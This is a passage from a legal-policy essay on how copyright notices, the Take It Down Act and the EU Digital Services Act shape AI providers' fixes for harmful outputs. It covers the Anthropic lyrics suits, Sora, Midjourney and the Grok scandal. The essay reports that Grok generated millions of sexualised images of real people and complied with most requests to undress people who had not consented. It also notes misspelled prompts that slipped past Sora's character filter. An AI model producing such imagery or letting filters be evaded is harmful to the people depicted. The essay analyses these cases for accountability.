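Notice mainly affects the size of the award. An owner who has registered a work in time can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Ignoring a detailed complaint is good evidence of wilfulness. In a suit over 499 songs, a finding of wilfulness would raise the maximum from about $15 million to about $75 million.

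A court makes only one such award for each work, however many copies the defendant made. In the cost model, the first copy after a complaint can therefore be expensive, while the hundredth adds little. A provider that has installed a reasonable filter can also argue that later leaks were not wilful. The damages rules thus encourage providers to install a competent filter for every work in the complaint, but give them less reason to reduce the remaining leaks or remove the works from the model.

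Notice has mattered less for contributory infringement since *Cox*, which requires a copyright owner to prove that the company intended its users to infringe. Such claims against AI generators continue, however. In May 2026 a federal judge let Disney and other studios proceed with direct and secondary claims against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026).

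### Anthropic and song lyrics

In October 2023, eight music publishers, including Universal and Concord, sued Anthropic because its chatbot Claude reproduced their lyrics. The following August they asked for an injunction covering both Claude's outputs and the use of lyrics to train future models.

Anthropic settled the first part of that request on 30 December 2024 by agreeing to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to future models and products. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved 'guardrails' in Anthropic AI dispute*, if the publishers report a failure, Anthropic must investigate and explain in writing when and how it will address the problem, or state that it will not. The agreement goes further than a takedown notice because it protects the same lyrics in each new model. But it sets no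 penalty for a recurrence, and Anthropic can decline a particular repair without breaching this term.

The agreement did not cover training, and in March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics. Brittain (2025) reports that she was not persuaded the training caused the publishers irreparable harm.

According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers say Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued. Anthropic says it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them. In both accounts, Anthropic responded with a filter on a class of outputs.

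The publishers allege that lyrics still get past Claude's guardrails. Their motion, Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), reports that Claude produced exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs when investigators asked for them directly, and that it also produced lyrics in response to dozens of indirect requests. Those results alone do not show how well the newer guardrails work. Complete Music Update's *Claude's AI lyrics cause market dilution say music publishers* quotes the publishers' claim that the guardrails have "failed to comprehensively prevent" copying, which could describe a filter that fails once in ten attempts or once in a million. Anthropic objects that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).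 This objection is weak for direct requests, since an ordinary fan would also ask for a song by its title.

The publishers have also used the guardrails as evidence against Anthropic. In March 2025 Lee dismissed the secondary claims, partly because the publishers had not shown that Anthropic knew of infringement by users. The publishers then alleged that the guardrails detected requests for lyrics and alerted the company each time. In October 2025 she ruled that, if this was true, Anthropic had "actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. A provider could therefore receive notice from its own filter, even if no rightsholder had complained.

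The publishers suing Anthropic dropped their secondary claims in April 2026, a few weeks after *Cox*. That ruling may explain why they dropped the contributory claim, but not why they dropped the vicarious one. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), they now argue that the guardrails prove Anthropic controls Claude's output and is therefore the direct infringer.

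Hamdani's point that basing liability on knowledge discourages monitoring applies here, but a provider without a filter also takes a risk, because a copyright owner can present the provider's inaction as wilful. A company that has already received a complaint from a large publisher is probably still safer installing the filter.

Lee heard arguments on fair use and direct infringement on 21 October 2026 and had not ruled when PayAuthors published its account three days later. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute. In a second suit, the publishers accuse Anthropic of taking lyrics from pirated books. In early November, a judge dismissed their claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them amend the complaint, according to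 Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### Midjourney and the studios' letters

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. They allege that Midjourney ignored their earlier letters asking it to stop copying their characters or to adopt the kind of safeguards that other generators used. The letters support the complaint's claim that the infringement was "calculated and willful" (quoted in Naraghi, *Major Studios Strike Back*).

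Two of the world's largest entertainment companies say that after they gave Midjourney notice, it went on releasing new versions that drew their characters, even though it already blocked some violent and sexual images. If this is true, their notice led to no repair. Warner Bros., which sued in September 2025, alleges that Midjourney first prevented subscribers from animating some infringing images, then lifted the restriction.

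Midjourney argues that its training is fair use and that any infringers are its users (Graphic Policy, *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps*, 2025). In July 2026 it asked for judgment on contributory claims on the ground that the studios had not alleged that it encouraged infringement (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The parties were still arguing over the exchange of evidence in August (Daily Journal, *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*, 2026). The court has allowed Midjourney to ask the studios limited questions about their own AI activities, including technological safeguards (Shumaker, *AI Copyright Showdown*). The answers might show which safeguards the studios consider practical.

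### Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Studios that did not want their characters in users' videos had to opt out, and clips of SpongeBob and Pokémon characters soon spread through the app. On 3 October, Sam Altman announced that rights holders would get finer control over characters, closer to an opt-in system. Three days later, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large Hollywood studios, publicly demanded further action.

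OpenAI introduced a class filter that refused many requests for well-known characters. A 404 Media reporter could still generate footage resembling the video game *Animal Crossing* by asking for "crossing aminal". In late October a Japanese trade body for publishers and studios asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission, a request that no output filter could satisfy.

Disney instead agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. As with YouTube's Content ID, the complaint led to a commercial deal. The deal ended after OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora.

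ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, faced similar complaints after it released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Disney and Paramount sent letters demanding that it stop using their characters, and on 16 February ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. The Motion Picture Association sent its own demand four days later, so its members evidently did not think the promise solved the problem. In March, news organisations reported that ByteDance had postponed the worldwide release, which goes further than filtering but only while the postponement lasts. ByteDance later offered the model in some other countries with blocks on real faces and unauthorised characters.

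Both companies acted within days and without a court order. Bad publicity and the prospect of licensing deals may have influenced them as much as legal risk did.

### Remedies that reach the source

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics, meaning its parameters contained enough information to reproduce them, and that this was itself an unlawful copy. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs.

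Under that reasoning, a filter that hides the lyrics from users leaves an infringing copy inside the model. OpenAI would need to license the songs, remove them through unlearning or retraining, or withdraw the model. The judgment could still be appealed. A week earlier, a London court had rejected a related argument in Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, holding that an image model that did not store copies of its training pictures was not itself an "infringing copy".

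*Bartz v. Anthropic* concerned an earlier stage, the collection of training data. In June 2025 a Californian judge held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but that fair use did not excuse its library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Wallis (2025) calls it the largest AI copyright settlement to that date. In September 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) was still pressing publishers to give up claims to money for books long out of print.

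Both cases concerned direct liability for the provider's own copying, and neither remedy was a response to notice about an output. GEMA used ChatGPT's answers as proof of what the model contained, so OpenAI could not have escaped the claim by blocking them. The *Bartz* plaintiffs sued over how Anthropic obtained their books and did not allege that Claude had reproduced them for users, so removing an output would not have resolved their claim. The settlement did not require Anthropic to retrain its models. Direct liability for copying gives a company reason to check its data before anyone complains.

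### Judging the provider's design

Anderson proposes to judge contributory infringement by how the developer designed its product. Under a 1984 Supreme Court decision about video recorders, a company is not liable merely for selling a product that has substantial lawful uses. Anderson would instead ask whether the developer could have adopted a feasible alternative that reduced infringement by more than it reduced the product's usefulness. He borrows this test from product liability, drawing on earlier work by Peter Menell and David Nimmer, and adds the developer's conduct after release as a factor. A court would consider whether the developer tested the model with hostile prompts, filtered requests and outputs, and shut out repeat infringers.

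The test could require a systemic fix. For example, removing duplicate works from the training data makes a model less likely to memorise them. If that was practical when the developer built the model, an output filter might not be enough to pass the test. Congress could protect developers who pass from vicarious liability, which currently weighs most heavily on companies that keep control over their users.

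Anderson raises a serious objection to his own proposal, which is that developers may avoid inventing new safeguards if every available one becomes compulsory. The market will not necessarily supply the missing incentive because, unlike car buyers, who want to avoid injury, some users prefer a generator that copies famous characters. Anderson suggests that outside groups might develop safeguards instead. *Cox* has since created a more immediate obstacle. The Supreme Court now requires intent, so lower courts can hardly adopt a negligence-like test, and the proposal probably needs an act of Congress.

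### A safe harbour with conditions

Lin and Guan would keep immunity, but only for companies that meet certain conditions. Data suppliers would disclose where their material came from. Developers would curate their data, limit memorisation and watermark outputs. Companies that offer the model to the public would filter outputs, handle complaints and exclude repeat infringers. A new division of the US Copyright Office would certify and audit companies.

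Developers would have to limit memorisation even before any copyright owner had found a copied work, and even if owners complained only to the companies that use the developers' models.

The main difficulty is that a company earns a certificate for its procedures, which may not work. A certified provider that had followed the approved method could keep its immunity while its model went on reproducing songs. Anderson's warning that fixed conditions may fall behind the technology applies here too. Lin and Guan would let the industry help update the technical standards, which should keep them practical but gives companies a chance to keep them weak.

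### Large complainants and scattered ones

Among the best-known complaints, those from large rights holders led to broader filters than those from individuals. Anthropic agreed to protect lyrics in future models, and OpenAI and ByteDance restricted whole groups of characters. When individuals complained that ChatGPT had defamed them, OpenAI blocked their names. If the studios' account is right, Midjourney is the clear exception to this pattern.

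The complainants' size and persistence may explain the difference, but this is an inference from a few publicised disputes, and the harms also differ. A publisher can supply the lyrics it wants a filter to recognise, but a defamed person cannot supply accusations that have not been generated yet. A publisher can also claim damages without proving a loss and can offer a licence.

It would be fairer to compare large and small owners of the same kind of work. If Claude refuses to reproduce independent writers' songs as reliably as Universal's, the publishers' complaint has protected small owners too. If it refuses only the songs of companies that sued, the filter is in effect a long list of narrow fixes.

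Scattered complaints have sometimes led a developer to address the training data itself. In December 2022, after many individual artists protested, Stability AI said it would leave their work out of the training data for its next image model if they registered an objection. Each artist had to find and use the register, so those who never heard of it did not benefit.

Individuals can also combine their claims. Most of GEMA's members could not have afforded to sue OpenAI, and few of the writers in *Bartz* would have sued alone over $3,000. A collecting society and a class action gave them the resources of a large rights holder. Defamed individuals have no collecting society, and a class action would be harder for them to bring because each false accusation needs its own proof.

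## The 48-hour rule for intimate images and its use against image generators

Someone who appears in a fake nude picture often owns no copyright in it, so she cannot send the copyright notices that record companies and film studios rely on. A newer American statute, the Take It Down Act, does not ban making such pictures, but it gives her another way to demand their removal. Its removal part, in force since 19 May 2026, gives platforms 48 hours to take an image down after the person shown in it asks. Its criminal part, in force since 19 May 2025, punishes people who publish intimate images without consent.

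### Publishing as a crime

The offence covers both real intimate images and "digital forgeries", which are intimate images that were made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. Under AGORA's *TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025)* (2025), prosecutors in a case about a fake image of an adult must prove that the defendant knowingly published it without that person's consent and either intended or caused harm. They must also show that the image depicts neither something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting nor a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For images of minors, the elements differ and the maximum is three years.

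This liability does not depend on notice, and it usually falls on the user. A provider could in principle be liable too, because section 230 does not protect it from federal prosecution. But the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that prosecutors would have to prove the company knowingly published the image, which typically requires actual awareness of what it shows. The Act also does not define "publish". A court might hold that sending a picture to one other person is not publishing it, and a provider could argue the same about a generator that returns a picture only to the user who requested it.

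Early evidence suggests that the new criminal offense did little to deter users. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three forums after the House of Representatives passed the bill in spring 2025 and, within a week, MrDeepfakes, a large site for such material, announced that it was closing. The study used trends in other pornography on the same forums to estimate the deepfake posting expected without these events. Actual posting stayed at or above the estimate on all three. The study cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the closure, which may have sent users to these forums. Its data end in September 2025, before the removal duty began.

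### What a platform must do after a request

The removal duty applies to "covered platforms". These include websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' material. They also include services that publish, host or make available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are most sites that choose their own content, such as a newspaper with a comments section.

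A request must be in writing and include a signature, contact details, enough information to locate the image, and a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. The person shown can authorise someone else to send the request. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith because the facts make it look unlawful, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

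The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these duties, and a platform can owe up to $53,088 for each violation. The Act does not give victims a right to sue a platform for violations.

A platform might argue that the removal duty does not cover fake images, because that part of the Act mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal part deals with digital forgeries separately. This argument looks weak, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and the FTC treats AI-made images as covered in its business guidance. The Congressional Research Service notes that platforms might also argue that section 230 still protects them, because Congress did not explain how the two statutes fit together.

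### One victim, several images

Suppose a former pupil uploads the schoolteacher's staff photograph to an image generator, gets a fake nude picture of her and posts it on a social network. If the teacher sends the network a removal request at nine on Monday morning, it must delete the post by nine on Wednesday morning. The network must also look for identical copies, so she does not have to report each one.

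On Thursday, a stranger who saved the picture uploads it again. The network could recognise the file by its digital fingerprint, but the Act does not expressly require it to block later uploads. In its guidance, the FTC only suggests that companies "consider" using fingerprints to do so and sharing them through StopNCII.org, which helps other platforms block the same image.

On Friday the pupil asks the generator for another picture of the teacher in a different pose. The new picture is not an identical copy, so the network has no duty to remove it until she finds it and sends a new request. The pupil could make dozens more that afternoon. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, warns in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that victims may struggle to keep up. She also notes that a fake picture of someone in a bikini or lingerie does not meet the Act's definition of an intimate image. Users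 often ask for such pictures. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) found that 54 per cent of the abusive conversations they identified with X's chatbot Grok involved changing the person into a sexualised outfit.

The generator's provider may have no duty under the Act. A general-purpose tool that shows its pictures only to the user is not mainly a forum, and publishing non-consensual images is probably not its regular business. Even if the Act covered the tool, the teacher could hardly locate a picture in someone else's private account. The provider is best placed to prevent Friday's picture, for example with a filter that blocks this class of image, but the teacher's request goes to the network that displays the picture.

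Because the Act penalises missed deadlines rather than recurrences, a company that runs both a network and a generator can reduce its penalties either by installing such a filter or by handling requests more reliably. Suppose the company receives 1,000 valid requests a year, spends $100 on each and misses the deadline for 1 per cent of them. If the FTC imposed the maximum penalty every time, the requests would cost the company $630,880 a year, and a filter that prevented 80 per cent of the images would save it about $505,000. If the company improved its complaints department and missed only one deadline in 1,000, the requests would cost $153,088, plus the extra staff, and the filter would save only about $122,000. As in the cost model, a more reliable narrow fix weakens the case for a broader one.

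### Enforcement since May 2026

When enforcement began on 19 May, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms. The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. Several of them offer image generators, but his letter, the FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, covers AI-made images only as material to remove after a request.

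The next day, the FTC warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told them that they appeared to lack a process for requesting removal. The warning template (FTC, 2026) lists no other specific violation. The agency gave each company 48 hours to get in touch about its plan to comply, and said it had not formally decided that anyone had broken the law.

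A nudify company could answer that charge by adding a form to its website, then keep selling the tool. The form would help few victims, because someone who finds a fake picture of herself on a social network seldom knows which tool made it. The letter left room for a broader case by mentioning the FTC's general power to act against unfair business practices and citing a 2018 case about the disclosure of intimate images. The FTC could argue that selling a tool for undressing people without their consent is itself unfair, but it did not make that argument in May.

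By early December 2026 the FTC did not appear to have announced a lawsuit, settlement or penalty under the removal rule. In May it said it was "actively monitoring compliance, investigating violations". In September, FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked victims to report platforms that miss the deadline. FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) describes an information event for librarians planned for December. Six months is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of a public case does not mean that the agency has been idle. But platforms still have no decided case showing what "reasonable efforts" involve or how the FTC will count violations.

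The Justice Department has acted more forcefully against some publishers. In June it seized websites that it said carried fake nude images of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizing a site takes down every picture on it, including those nobody reported, but people can still make new ones if the tools remain available.

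### The 2024 audit of X

The best evidence that a legal duty speeds up removal predates the Act. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used AI to create nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts. They reported the posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and the rest under X's policy against non-consensual nudity.

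| Result | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts X removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | No removals |
| Accounts X temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Since every account had posted the same five pictures, X deleted some copies of each picture and left identical copies online. In a preliminary test, a copyright report about one copy did not lead X to remove another, even when the same account had posted both. The Act's duty to look for copies therefore asks for more than X did in response to a copyright notice.

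The audit was small, and X handled reports about the same woman in batches, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five separate decisions. The posts also averaged about eight views, so moderators may have given them low priority. Yet the copyright posts were just as obscure, and X removed all of them within about a day. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Li as saying, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." She added that victims still have to search for the images and start again when they reappear on another website.

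Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reviewed 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found some way to report fake intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added a reporting option that names the Act. Indicator did not submit test images, so its review does not show whether platforms respond in time, but repeating the 2024 audit would.

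### False requests and over-removal

Law professor Jess Miers calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship" in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog. Pfefferkorn argues in more detail that the Act recreates the heckler's veto that the court in *Zeran* feared. It gives platforms little time to check requests, protects them when they remove content in good faith, sets no penalty for requests made in bad faith, and does not require platforms to offer uploaders an appeal. She is particularly worried about false requests against trans people and against sex workers who consented to publication. She also fears for political speech, and President Trump has told Congress that he intends to use the law himself.

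Copyright law gives uploaders more protection by letting them file a counter-notice, but that procedure would work badly for intimate images. A stalker could get a picture back online by filling in a form, unless the victim went to court. Li and colleagues also point out that X passes the name and street address in a copyright report to the person who posted the image. Speed matters too, because online posts tend to get most of their attention in the first day or so.

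These reasons justify fast removal, but not the lack of an appeal. A platform could remove the image at once and restore it only if staff find the uploader's evidence of consent convincing. Congress could also penalise knowingly false requests without threatening honest victims. Pfefferkorn, who thinks the rule could do a lot of good, wants platforms to publish how many requests they receive and reject, and how many decisions they later reverse. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how often people abuse the system.

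Neither side of this dispute expects the rule to change image generators. A platform that deletes every reported image has no more reason to ask how the user made it than a platform that checks reports carefully.

### Fingerprints, shorter deadlines and rules for tools

The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would cover realistic AI copies of a person's face or voice, whether intimate or not. After a notice, a platform that hosts users' material would have to remove the copy and use its digital fingerprint to catch later uploads. This would catch Thursday's upload in the teacher's case but not Friday's picture, which has a different fingerprint. The bill would also create liability for products primarily designed to produce unauthorised copies. That might cover some nudify tools, but probably not a general-purpose generator that some users abuse.

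In February 2026 India cut the deadline for acting on a victim's complaint about an intimate image from 24 hours to two. The same rules require services that let users create synthetic media to take reasonable technical measures against non-consensual intimate images. That month Britain's government proposed a 48-hour limit, with fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. It wanted victims to report an image only once, after which platforms would block further uploads.

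| Rule | Time to remove a reported image | Later upload of the same image | Newly generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | 48 hours | No express duty to block it | New request |
| NO FAKES bill | As soon as technically and practically feasible | Platform blocks fingerprint matches | New notice |
| India's 2026 rules | 2 hours | Depends on the platform's general duties | The generator must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
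| British proposal | 48 hours | Platforms block it after one report | New report |

A two-hour limit spares the victim almost two days of exposure compared with the American 48-hour rule, but it leaves hardly any time to check whether a complaint is true. It also does not stop the generator from producing another such image. Of the four, only India's rules directly require general-purpose generators to prevent these images, and that duty applies even without a complaint.

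Minnesota has gone further by banning nudification technology itself, and a European Union ban on such systems began to apply in December 2026. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued in July to block Minnesota's law. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for the company, thinks the law is far too broad and probably violates the First Amendment. A removal rule avoids part of this problem because it deals with one identified picture at a time, whereas a ban on tools requires distinguishing in advance between a nudify app and an ordinary photo editor that can do the same thing.

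## Duties to reduce risk before any report: the Digital Services Act and the Grok case

Under a removal rule, a platform has no duty until a victim finds an image and asks for its deletion. The European Union's Digital Services Act has such rules for hosts, but it also requires the largest services to look for risks and reduce them before anyone complains. Those duties already applied to X when its chatbot Grok began producing sexualised pictures of real people in very large numbers at the end of 2025.

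### The yearly cycle

The duties cover services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission designates as very large online platforms or search engines. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes the duties as obligations to assess and mitigate harms that come from a system's own design.

Article 34 requires the company to assess its risks at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The assessment must cover the spread of illegal content and the service's effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, gender-based violence, minors and people's health. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks. The Act's examples include redesigning a feature, testing an algorithm and handling complaints faster, so a company can choose a systemic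 fix, a class filter or better takedown, provided it works.

An outside auditor checks the company's compliance every year, and the company pays for the audit. If the auditor objects to something, the company has a month to adopt the recommended changes or explain why it will not. Under Article 42, the company sends the risk assessment, the list of measures and the audit to the Commission, and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit, without confidential details. Scott and Jahangir (2026), who helped make the reports searchable with an AI tool, call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

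The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The fine does not depend on how many victims complain, so it avoids the weakness of the notice rule in the cost model. If the provider in that example had a turnover of $1 billion, the maximum fine would be $60 million. Even a 2 per cent chance of paying it would have an expected cost of $1.2 million, more than the $1 million systemic fix. But the provider would probably try the $50,000 class filter first, and if the Commission accepted the filter as effective, the underlying fault would remain.

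### What ChatGPT's designation adds

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so no risk assessment of ChatGPT under these rules was due by early December.

The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). If ChatGPT searches the web for the schoolteacher and then invents a conviction, OpenAI will have to treat that type of error as a possible risk to fundamental rights. But many conversations never involve a web search, and OpenAI could argue that these fall outside the designated service. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the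 chat function as a "related system", which Article 34 also covers, but the Commission has not decided whether it is one.

The designation also gives outside researchers a right to request data to study these risks. They could use the data to examine how often ChatGPT invents accusations against people who have never complained.

### Douek's case against correcting errors one by one

The law professor Evelyn Douek made the best-known argument for this kind of regulation in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2022). She argues that lawmakers wrongly imagine a platform as a court, in which moderators apply rules to one post at a time and users can appeal. On that view, platforms become accountable by giving each user a better hearing.

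Douek thinks a focus on individual posts leaves out the most important decisions. Before any moderator sees a post, the company has chosen how to rank posts, what its automated filters look for, how many mistakes it will tolerate and which languages get the most staff. A company making millions of decisions a day will inevitably make errors, and it can only choose which kinds to make more often. Reversing a single decision leaves those choices in place, and the people who appeal don't represent everyone affected. She warns that individual review can become "accountability theater". She would instead require companies to publish plans for their moderation systems, keep records, and separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying.

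Her argument applies even more strongly to generated answers, because deleting one false answer about the teacher does not stop the model from producing another.

The main reply is that an average can improve while one person's situation does not. Suppose a provider reduces the number of people its model falsely says have convictions from 10,000 a year to 1,000. A regulator would rightly count that as a success, but if the teacher is among the 1,000, she still needs someone to correct the answer about her. People who have unusual names, or who speak a language with few users, are especially likely to be overlooked in an overall figure. Complaints also reveal faults that the company's own tests missed. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), the law professor Kate Klonick also disputes Douek's account of how other scholars understand moderation.

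Douek's argument is a convincing reason not to rely on individual complaints alone, but it does not justify abolishing them. The Digital Services Act uses both individual complaints and duties to reduce risk, and the Commission can examine a company's complaint system as part of the company's risk measures.

### Grok's edit button

People had warned X about Grok months before the scandal. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that users were replying to women's photographs on X by asking Grok to remove the women's clothes, and that Grok responded with pictures of them in bikinis or lingerie. That August, a reporter at The Verge found that xAI's new video tool would undress Taylor Swift even when the user hadn't asked for nudity.

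In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the platform using Grok. A user could also reply to someone's photograph with a short instruction, and Grok would post the result publicly under the original. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared an image of himself in a bikini, and use of the tool rose sharply.

Two estimates, both published on 22 January 2026, measured what followed.

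| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days from 29 December | 9 days from 31 December |
| Images Grok posted | About 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
| Method | Classified a random sample of 20,000 images, with a manual check of those that seemed to show children | Ran a sample through image-recognition models and checked some results by hand |
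| What it counted | Realistic sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear or underwear | Sexualised images of women |
| Estimate | About 3 million, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children | At least 1.8 million |

The estimates differ mainly because the newspaper counted a narrower category and chose a cautious figure. The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the Center's sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, but the Center's category was broader than that legal term because it included children in revealing clothes. The Center also did not examine the original photographs or the users' instructions, so it could not say how many of the 3 million images were made without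 consent.

### Three restrictions and what tests found

X first treated the images as a problem of user behaviour. In early January it said it removed illegal material and permanently suspended the accounts responsible. Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. These measures addressed only individual images and users, and Grok kept producing such images.

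| Date in 2026 | Change | Type | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | X deletes illegal images and suspends users | Narrow fix | Grok continues to post sexualised images in large numbers |
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers can get images from Grok's public account | Systemic fix, but a partial one | The number of images falls; free users can still use the edit button and Grok's separate app and website |
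| 14 January | X stops the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothes, and blocks such images in places where they are illegal | Class filter | Reporters still obtain sexualised images and videos from other versions of Grok |

The paywall counts as a systemic fix because it changed who could use the product, but it did not stop subscribers from undressing people in images. A spokesman for the British prime minister said the paywall turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

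The filter of 14 January was better targeted, but it covered only some of the places where people could use Grok. The Guardian soon used Grok's separate web tool to turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and could post the results on X. Between 14 and 16 January, Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues, all clothed, and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43. With so few requests, the fall from 82 to 67 per cent could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so other developers had already found workable safeguards.

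Neither company announced in January that it had retrained the model, and deletion was incomplete. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that xAI later also sued a user it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. Such a suit may deter other users, but it is another narrow fix in the sense used here.

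### Governments respond

The two main restrictions came just after official action, so it is hard to credit them to complaints from the people in the pictures. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok, and X introduced the paywall within a day. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that weekend. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X, which could lead to fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January, the day X announced its filter. Two days later he sent xAI a demand to stop. Press coverage was intense throughout, so the dates cannot show which pressure mattered most.

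Ofcom's investigation concerned only X, the social network where the illegal images spread. The regulator explained in February that British law did not let it investigate how the separate Grok service created the images, because the law covers chatbots only in certain circumstances.

On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report beforehand (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). These questions concern the decision to launch Grok, so X could not answer them by showing that it deleted every reported picture.

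British and Irish data protection authorities opened investigations in February, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris office. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* lists formal investigations by the Commission, Ofcom and both data protection authorities. The Commission's case was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. No final decision by Ofcom, the data protection authorities or California appears to be public.

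The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid blue checkmarks, among other things, but not over these images. The fine was the first under the Act and followed a two-year investigation. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. X is still challenging the fine in court, and the US Justice Department has applied to support the company, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). If the Grok case moved at the same speed, the Commission would decide it in early 2028, and X would agree on remedies later that year.

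### What X's risk reports left out

Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports that X produced under the Act and found that none mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. She examined the legal and technical links between the two services and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. The reports also dealt with protecting minors mainly through age checks. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item".

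The third report probably came too early to cover the edit button. But Grok had been producing images on X since 2024, and the Act required a separate assessment before any launch with a critical impact. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that X had few people to do such work, with only two or three on Grok's safety team for most of 2025.

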